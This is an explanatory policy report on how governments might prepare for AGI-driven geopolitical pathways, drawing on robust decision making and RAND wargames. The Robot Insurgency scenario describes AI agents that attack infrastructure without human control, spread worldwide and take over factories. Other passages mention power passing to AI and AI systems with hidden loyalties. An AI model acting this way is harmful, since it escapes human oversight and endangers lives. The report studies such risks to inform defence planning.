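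The United States began its atomic bomb programme largely because it feared that Germany would build a bomb first. The fear was reasonable, since Germany had excellent physicists and nobody in Washington could be sure what they were doing. By late 1944 American investigators had found that the German programme was far behind, but the American work continued. Soviet spies followed it closely, and the Soviet Union soon had a bomb of its own. A largely imaginary race with Germany was followed by a real one with the Soviet Union. American plans to win a race to AGI could likewise help persuade Beijing that it needs to race.

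Avoiding preparation can also be disastrous. *Surprise Attack* (Betts, 1982) describes how Stalin had plenty of warning that Germany would invade in 1941 but believed he could prevent an invasion by avoiding "provocative" defensive measures. Germany invaded anyway, and the Soviet army was badly unprepared.

These cases suggest that it matters whether a preparation would threaten anyone. Backup power stations and protected hospital computers give a rival little to fear, but a secret project to build a superintelligence first gives it a great deal to fear and may also become a target. Schelling noted that "a fine deterrent can make a superb target", and the American fleet became one after it moved to Hawaii, partly to discourage Japan.

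### When to prepare

Preparing now is worthwhile only if it achieves something that waiting would not. Let *p* be the probability of the pathway and *L* the loss it would cause. Let *a* be the share of the loss that preparation would prevent if it started now, and *b* the share it would prevent if it started at the first clear warning. If *C* is the cost, including any harm the preparation does, then it pays to start now when

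*p*(*a* − *b*)*L* > *C*.

(The formula leaves out what a government that waits would have to spend after a warning, which is small on average when *p* is small.)

With a 1 percent chance, a $6 trillion loss and no warning, preparation that prevents a tenth of the loss is worth $6 billion. If a government could start at the first warning and still prevent 8 percent of the loss, starting now is worth only $1.2 billion. The case for preparing early is therefore strongest when the loss is irreversible, warning is short and the hedge is cheap. These are rough judgments of how the six pathways compare:

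| Pathway | Could people undo it? | Likely warning | Is there a cheap hedge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One state cancels the others' military power | Hardly, once rivals are disarmed | Little, if sensors improve in secret | For some of the danger |
| One economy outgrows the rest | At first, but less each year | Years of growth and trade figures | For some of the danger |
| A government goes to war to avoid falling behind | No | Perhaps weeks | Yes |
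| Power passes to a few people or to AI | Perhaps not | Little for a plot, years for a gradual change | Yes |
| Dangerous abilities spread to everyone | Most attacks, but not the release of a model | Months | Yes for hacking, less so for epidemics |
| Governments halt development | Probably, unless the enforcers keep their powers | Months of negotiation | Little need |

The case for preparing early is strongest for preventive war and a seizure of power. Governments can watch a rival's economic growth for years before they need expensive measures, though a country with bargaining power, such as the Netherlands, should act sooner. A government that wanted new submarines would also have to order them long before any warning.

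A low probability is a good reason not to prepare for an event if people could repair the damage, if there would be time to respond, or if every available preparation would cost more than it saves. It is also a good reason to reject a drastic or threatening measure, even when a cheap one is worthwhile. If nothing a government could do would change the outcome, it should not spend money on preparing even for a likely event.

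The reason an event seems unlikely also matters. Weitzman worries less about asteroids than about climate change, partly because astronomers know a good deal about asteroid orbits and past collisions. A government can safely leave an event alone if people have measured its probability and found it to be low. If the event seems unlikely only because it has never happened and few people have studied it, the government should pay for a study before deciding whether to plan for it. A few analysts working for a year would cost a few million dollars, and they might find that the danger is even smaller than it looked.

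## How can planners prepare without knowing which pathway will occur?

Governments will have to choose how to prepare before they know which of the six pathways, if any, will occur. If they plan only for the most likely one, they stay exposed to the other five. Separate plans for all six would be expensive, and some measures that guard against one pathway make another more likely.

Robust planning means choosing measures that do tolerably well across many futures, even if they are not the best in any one of them. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a RAND study (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), turned this idea into a method called robust decision making. The method is meant for deep uncertainty, when people do not know or cannot agree on how the main forces work, how likely different outcomes are, or how good each would be. AGI is uncertain in all three ways. For example, analysts disagree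 about whether a lead in AI would grow or shrink, and an American and a Chinese planner would disagree about whether The New '90s was a success.

### Testing a plan against hundreds of futures

In robust decision making, analysts start with a plan and look for futures in which it fails, rather than predicting the future and then looking for the best plan. The method builds on assumption-based planning but uses a computer for much of the searching. The analysts agree with the decision-makers on goals and uncertainties, run a model with hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions, and look for what the failures have in common. They then change the plan and test it again.

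*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes how RAND tested a Southern California water agency's plan in 200 possible futures. In 2005 the agency planned to meet growing demand by using 75 percent more groundwater and 600 percent more recycled water, but it ignored climate change. In about 120 of the futures, the plan and any water shortages together cost at least 20 percent more than the agency had expected. Costs ran that high only when three things happened together: rainfall fell by at least a tenth, less of it soaked into the ground, and climate change affected imported water more than expected.

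The agency could avoid most of these failures without changing its first steps. If it compared supply with demand every five years and acted when the gap passed a set limit, failures fell to about 30. It chose this adaptive version and added more recycling and water storage, which cut failures to 25.

The method can also settle an argument between people who disagree about the odds. In 2007 the American Congress debated and then renewed a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance. The Treasury and the Congressional Budget Office had expected the guarantee to cost taxpayers money, because they assumed that Congress would pay nothing to uninsured owners after a big attack. RAND varied 17 uncertain factors and found that the likelihood of a very large attack and the amount Congress would pay uninsured owners mattered most. In its analysis, the guarantee saved taxpayers money unless Congress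 paid those owners almost nothing.

AGI is a harder subject than water supply because engineers know roughly how rain reaches an aquifer, but nobody has an agreed model of how AGI would lead to war or dominance. Analysts could simulate thousands of AGI scenarios, but the number that ended in failure would depend on the assumptions they chose. In Sytsma's 4,000 simulated races between two economies, for example, most of the enormous gaps appeared when a lead in technology was self-reinforcing. Planners who distrust the totals can still look for early signs that this is happening.

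The basic reasoning doesn't require a computer. Suppose a government compares four plans in three futures. These invented numbers are its losses, including the cost of the plan:

| Plan | AI progress stalls | One country gains a sudden lead | AGI spreads to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Race to build AGI first | 20 | 10 | 90 |
| Keep advanced AI in a few hands | 20 | 90 | 20 |
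| Protect networks, hospitals and supplies | 10 | 40 | 40 |

A plan's regret is how much more it loses in a given future than the best plan for that future. Racing is the best plan if one country gains a sudden lead, but its regret is 70 if AGI spreads. Protection is never the best plan, but its regret never exceeds 30.

Choosing by regret ignores probability, so it can lead planners to spend too much on protection. If the two bad futures together have less than a one in seven chance, waiting has a lower expected loss than protection. If protection cost 1 instead of 10 and worked just as well, it would have a lower expected loss than waiting whenever that chance was above about 1.4 percent. For unlikely pathways, planners should therefore look for measures that are cheap as well as robust.

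### What to watch and what to do

A government following the water agency's example would take a few cheap steps now and decide in advance which developments would lead it to do more. The table gives one signpost, one hedge and one preventive action for each pathway. Most are suggestions based on how each pathway would unfold, and no government has tested them as a set.

| Pathway | Signpost | Hedge | Action that could make it less likely |
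|---|---|---|---|
| One state cancels the others' military power | A nuclear power suddenly changes its submarine patrols or builds launchers much faster than planned | Protect the links that carry launch orders, and start designing replacements for vulnerable weapons | Rivals agree not to interfere with one another's nuclear command systems |
| One economy outgrows the rest | A large economy grows ten percentage points faster than the others for two years | Sign long contracts for access to AI and keep some computing power at home | Suppliers of chip machines and materials bargain together for a share of the gains |
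| A government goes to war to avoid falling behind | A government calls a rival's AI project intolerable and starts dispersing its own researchers and chips | Spread data centres and chip stocks over several regions | The leading state accepts limits on how it would use AGI |
| Power passes to a few people or to AI | An army or ministry loses the staff who could do a task without AI | Keep trained people and manual procedures | Outside auditors check AI systems for hidden loyalties before governments buy them |
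| Dangerous abilities spread to everyone | Novices with AI do much better in a laboratory trial than novices without it | Watch for unusual outbreaks and keep vaccine factories ready | Developers guard dangerous models against theft and delay publishing them |
| Governments halt development | Negotiators agree that inspectors may switch off other countries' chips | Secure a vote on the enforcing council and an expiry date for its powers | Companies fix the security failures that could cause a frightening accident |

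Economic growth is the easiest warning sign to monitor. If a state with a quarter of world output grew at 30 percent a year and everyone else grew at 3 percent, its share would be about 35 percent after two years and 40 percent after three. Its rivals would notice the change while they still produced most of the world's output.

The laboratory signpost would need a bigger trial than the one biologists ran in 2025 with 153 people. If 6 percent of novices finish the work without AI, researchers would need about 350 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that AI had doubled the rate. A government could pay for such a trial every year, but it would learn only what that year's models could do.

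Military signposts are the least reliable, because states hide their best sensors. A rival's strange behaviour may be the only visible evidence, and that rival might be reacting to a false rumour. A cyberattack that did lasting strategic damage would be a better signpost, because it would suggest that the usual limits on cyber operations were weakening. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, Sulmeyer (2026) identifies three characteristics that have mostly confined known cyber operations to tactical uses, and expects AI to change each, though not equally.

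A signpost is useful only if someone has decided what to do when it appears. In *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus*, Hodgson, Horton and Malone (2025) advise governments to set up a framework for such decisions now, although nobody knows when AI will be able to plan and carry out cyberattacks or how well it will do so. In *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026) write that it may be too late to shape a technology's uses once people have it.

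### Rehearsing the day after AGI

RAND puts officials through an imaginary crisis to test how they might react. In a two-hour game that requires no preparation, ten to sixteen people play the American president's most senior security advisers, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser. In the first of two turns, the players hear about a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future, question an expert and recommend a response. In the second, the crisis changes, usually for the worse, and they decide again.

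RAND ran the Two Moonshots scenario six times. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that players first learned that China's Communist Party had approved a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company said it had crossed a threshold it called AGI and asked for government help. The players needed to know whether either claim was technically believable.

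Their choices depended heavily on how large and lasting they expected the advantage of being first to be. Those who expected a big advantage wanted aggressive action and were more willing to bypass the government's normal procedures. Those who feared losing control of AI more than losing to China were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing. All of them saw the same evidence, so a president might get opposite advice depending on which advisers were present.

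*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise about a different crisis. A cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and water and power systems kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later the players learn that AI agents carried out the attack without human control, have spread around the world and are taking over factories.

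The players' responses depended on whom they blamed. If they blamed China, they regarded the event as an act of war and wanted to move forces to stop China from acting elsewhere, for example around Taiwan. If they blamed terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If they blamed AI agents, they needed China's immediate help to lock down networks. The United States could hardly threaten China while asking for its help.

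A rough calculation shows why attribution matters. Suppose that threatening an innocent China would do 100 units of harm and cooperating with a guilty one would do 30. The government should then threaten China only if it is more than 77 percent sure that China is guilty, and players in the first turn were nowhere near that sure.

They therefore looked for steps that made sense whoever was to blame, such as strengthening the defences of power grids and military communications, and cutting off data centres that attackers might have taken over. They also wanted things that no one can improvise in a crisis:

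- experts who can quickly analyse an AI system and trace its origin
- a way to shut down particular robots and vehicles without shutting down all of them
- communications that a hostile AI system could not read or block
- backups for finance, food and health care
- a back channel to China about out-of-control AI

Players disagreed about whether to encourage the public to destroy dangerous machines, because some feared that people would wreck the equipment needed for recovery. Nobody knew the AI agents' goals or how to communicate with them.

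RAND has since run many more of these games. Girven, a RAND researcher, reported that his team had run nine scenarios 52 times in a year, for more than 1,400 player hours, and according to RAND's page *"Day After" AGI Games*, the number of simulations is now in the hundreds. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers ten runs with 119 participants. In that scenario, someone accidentally releases a virus designed with AI, which causes a pandemic, while governments and armed groups race to get similar weapons. The players' top priority was better biological surveillance and early warning, but they disagreed about whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people who might misuse them.

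### What the games cannot show

Some of these findings follow from the way RAND wrote the scenarios. Players in Robot Insurgency did not know who had attacked them, so they understandably wanted better attribution. If the scenario had named the attacker and taken away the government's money, they might have asked for a larger budget instead.

RAND's own analysts picked out the main themes from notes, and the published studies do not report how many players favoured each option. Robot Insurgency had 50 players, of whom 17 were current or former officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. In the third run, nine of the 12 players were junior analysts. RAND invited people partly because they had worked on AI, so the players may have taken AGI more seriously than a typical cabinet would.

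Nobody plays China in the games, so players can ask for a back channel to Beijing but can't learn whether anyone there would answer. The games also begin after the disaster has happened, so they give no evidence about how likely it was. A player's wish for a new capability doesn't prove that it would help. RAND has proposed a better test, which is to run the scenario again with the capability already in place and see whether players decide differently.

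In *A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War*, Harding and Dickson conclude from separate war games at the think tank CSIS that American policymakers have no coherent framework for thinking about cyber conflict. This makes RAND's finding about missing plans more credible, though the players in both cases came from the same policy world.

### Strategies for a whole country

Most plans for AGI aim at one outcome, such as winning the race or stopping it. Frelinger and Mueller's Rideout strategy comes closer to robust planning because it aims to avoid disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course AI takes, and to leave leaders with as many choices as possible afterwards. It draws on developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. Just as submarines made a surprise nuclear attack less attractive, an AI industry that could survive sabotage would be a less tempting target.

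The strategy helps most against preventive war, and it also helps against a rival with new weapons. It helps much less against a coup or a gradual transfer of power to AI, since those start within a country. Some of its defences could alarm a rival. For example, a missile shield that protects the United States from a first strike would also protect it from China's retaliation if the United States struck first.

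*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) makes an economic case for resilience. Jackson divides competition over AI into five races: to build AGI, to use AI in the economy, to supply it to the world, to apply it to military power and intelligence, and to avoid a large disaster. He expects frequent accidents, drawing on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some accidents are inevitable in systems with many parts that affect one another in unforeseen ways and too little slack for people to catch mistakes. Companies are now adding fast-acting AI agents to systems that already fit this description. Jackson argues that what matters is AI's net benefit over the years, after subtracting the losses from accidents.

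Suppose one country starts using AGI three years before another. Each earns 100 a year from it, but the leader loses 40 a year to accidents and the follower only 20. The leader nets 60 a year and the follower 80, so the follower catches up 12 years after the leader began, or 21 years if it loses 30 a year. Jackson says that even modest advantages in resilience could put a country that loses the sprint ahead in the long run. That is true in this example, but the leader could use those years to build a lead that grows by itself. His argument also helps little if a single accident could do irreparable damage.

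Resilience has the advantage that work on it can begin without a treaty. Jackson notes that local governments, firms and individuals can all contribute, as they did in civil defence and in preparing for terrorism after 2001.

### Proving that a winner would hold back

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, try to solve the commitment problem that could lead a declining state to attack. They ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not "trample" them, meaning threaten their survival, even if AGI made that easy. They doubt that anyone could fully reassure rivals who were certain that the United States would gain overwhelming power and wanted to use it against them, but rivals are unlikely to be certain of either.

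In the earlier example of preventive war, the declining state attacked if it thought there was more than a one-third chance of losing its bargaining power. The loss would require AGI to make dominance possible, the United States to get there first, and the United States to use its power against the declining state. Suppose Chinese leaders put the chances at 80, 80 and 60 percent. Multiplied together, these give about 38 percent, so they attack. If the United States could lower the last figure to 50 percent, the total would fall to 32 percent and they would wait, so a small amount of reassurance can be enough to prevent a war.

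Rivals have two reasons to doubt promises of restraint. First, a president who broke a public pledge would lose some reputation, but that might seem trivial beside permanent dominance. Second, leaders change. If each new administration has a 10 percent chance of being aggressive, the chance that at least one of the next five will be is about 41 percent. For the next two it is 19 percent, so a promise is easier to trust if the rival expects to catch up within a few years.

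Patell and Guest therefore look for measures that no one could reverse without some loss, or that would make trampling impossible. The more practical ones include diplomacy, rules on who may use powerful AI inside the government, limits on war powers, and a commitment to other countries' sovereignty in the documents that set out how AI models should behave. Hardware might also prevent anyone from building AI with certain abilities. They consider other ideas speculative, such as holding capabilities in escrow or designing systems that degrade automatically.

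The government would need to bind AI companies too, because rivals may not see much difference between the companies and the state. Patell and Guest quote research showing that Chinese military researchers treated the achievements of Google DeepMind, a private firm, as part of American state power. A rule that one president writes into an AI model is weak evidence of restraint if the next president can order engineers to remove it. Restraint would work best in addition to the Rideout measures, since a rival that could survive a broken promise would have less need to trust the promise. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* also proposes a mix of mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats to sabotage a rival's AI.

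### Planning for the crisis itself

Other advice is about having options ready. CNAS advises rehearsing ways to stop Chinese AGI or copy it. This would hedge against a Chinese lead, but it could also convince Beijing that it had to hurry. Chorev and Predd recommend that leaders, whether or not they are optimistic about AI, prepare for hard choices that events could force on them this decade. They want Washington to take practical steps now that reduce risks and "turbocharge" American competitiveness. Their advice to assume the worst is sensible for an emergency plan, but it would be a poor guide to what a rival intends.

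Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, look for what all these camps need. They name two conditions that depend on each other: a world in which people living with AI keep real control over their lives, and enough stability among rival states to build that world. Beijing could share these goals, but planners would still have to work out which measures to choose.

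### When one safeguard weakens another

Few measures help against all the pathways, because a measure that makes one less likely can make another more likely. This table gives a rough judgment of whether each measure would raise or lower the chance of each pathway. Dominance by any state counts, including the state that adopts the measure.

| Measure | Military dominance | Economic dominance | Preventive war | Seizure of power | Spread to everyone | Coercive halt |
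|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls on chips | Mixed | Mixed | Raises | Little effect | Lowers | Lowers |
| One central state project | Raises | Raises | Raises | Raises | Lowers | Mixed |
| Publishing the best models | Lowers | Lowers | Lowers | Lowers | Raises | Mixed |
| Resilience at home | Lowers | Little effect | Lowers | Lowers | Lowers | Little effect |
| Believable restraint | Lowers | Little effect | Lowers | Little effect | Little effect | Little effect |
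| International inspection | Lowers | Lowers | Mixed | Mixed | Lowers | Raises |

Export controls make Chinese dominance less likely and American dominance more likely, and they help keep dangerous AI away from small groups. But they can also create the fear that leads to war. In the same example of preventive war, a state that sees a 25 percent chance of losing its bargaining power expects about 39 from waiting and 35 from fighting, so it waits. If tighter controls raise that chance to 40 percent, it expects only 32 from waiting, so it attacks. Washington could offset this by pairing each new control with a reassurance, such as supervised access to computing power for medicine and industry. In November 2026 it instead restricted remote access to advanced chips as well.

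A central state project would be easier to guard than several companies. Suppose five companies each have an independent 10 percent chance every year of losing their best model to thieves. The chance that at least one does is 41 percent a year. A single well-guarded project might cut that to 5 percent, but it would also put the strongest AI under one chain of command. Suppose this raised the yearly chance of a seizure of power from 0.1 to 0.5 percent. The project would then do more harm than good if a seizure were more than 90 times as bad as a theft. A seizure could well be that much worse, since it might be permanent, while a theft gives rivals something they may soon build anyway.

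If everyone can download the leading model, no state or general has sole use of it, and nobody needs to attack a laboratory to avoid being left behind. But criminals can download it too, and no one can recall it once it has been released.

There are options between full release and full secrecy. Developers can publish test results and safety methods while keeping the model private, or give hospitals and software companies early access so they can fix their weaknesses. A government could also let companies publish models until a signpost appears, such as a positive result in the laboratory trial, and then restrict later models. This copies the water agency's approach, but it would work only if the trial measured each model before its release. A water agency can still build a reservoir after it finds a shortage, whereas a trial that finished a month after a model's release would come too late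 to restrict that model.

Resilience measures conflict least with the others, which is a good reason to start with them. But they don't address every pathway. For example, backup power stations do not stop a president from stealing an election or a rival's economy from growing at 30 percent a year.

### What governments have in place

By late 2026 governments had some of the measures that players in RAND's games asked for, mostly in an early form. The United States and China had agreed on a channel for reporting serious AI incidents, and six companies had signed the voluntary White House accord. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, though neither country accepted any inspection. The European Union requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents, but it is unclear whether this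 covers models they use only in-house. Britain's AI Security Institute runs its own tests on models.

Attribution was still weak. OpenAI itself told the world who had attacked Hugging Face. A company with more to hide, or a government, might have kept quiet, leaving investigators to start with the victim's computers.

### What middle powers can do

Countries without leading AI companies can still prepare, and some have begun running exercises. *AI National Security Scenarios*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, grew out of a full-day exercise held in spring 2025 with Canada's Privy Council Office, the department that supports the prime minister. It urges governments to act immediately on the most difficult scenarios, because they are becoming more plausible and there may be little time.

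Shamir, van Soest and colleagues ran games like RAND's in Germany, the Netherlands and France for *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (2026). Fifteen to twenty senior officials in each country played cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional model built with government support, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second turn, a rival company released an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards, and the ministers lost most of their influence.

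The ministers had trouble acting against a company that their government had funded and praised, because doing so meant admitting a mistake and damaging a national asset. France, whose government has supported the AI company Mistral, would face the same difficulty. The ministers also had to rely on the company's account of the risks. They had no agreed definition of a national crisis, so they spent time debating whether they were in one.

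Most rich countries could adopt the players' answers. A government can decide now how many hospital shutdowns or how much damage will count as a national crisis, and find out which power and water systems are most exposed. It can also require access to test results as a condition of public funding, so that it does not have to ask for them during an attack.

Testing is expensive for one small country, but several could share a laboratory. If a good team costs $50 million a year, ten countries could pay $5 million each. They would have to agree beforehand on who sees the results. The officials in the European games disagreed about whether to share warnings only with trusted allies or more widely, including with possible adversaries.

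Poorer countries have fewer choices, though some of the most useful ones are cheap. A tax office that keeps offline copies of its records can recover from an attack like the one on Costa Rica, and a health ministry that trains staff to report unusual illnesses benefits even if no one ever misuses AI. Poorer countries could also ask richer ones for a standing promise of help, which would be more reliable if it came from several countries in different regions.

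Middle powers that supply the AI industry can influence the race. The Netherlands already blocks sales of ASML's most advanced machines to China, so it shares responsibility for the fear that such controls cause there. The Dutch government could offer to keep the controls only if Washington guaranteed Dutch access to AGI and took steps to show Beijing that it would hold back. Washington could threaten ASML in response, since the company's machines contain American parts. The Dutch would have a better chance if Japan, which also makes essential chip equipment, made the same demands.
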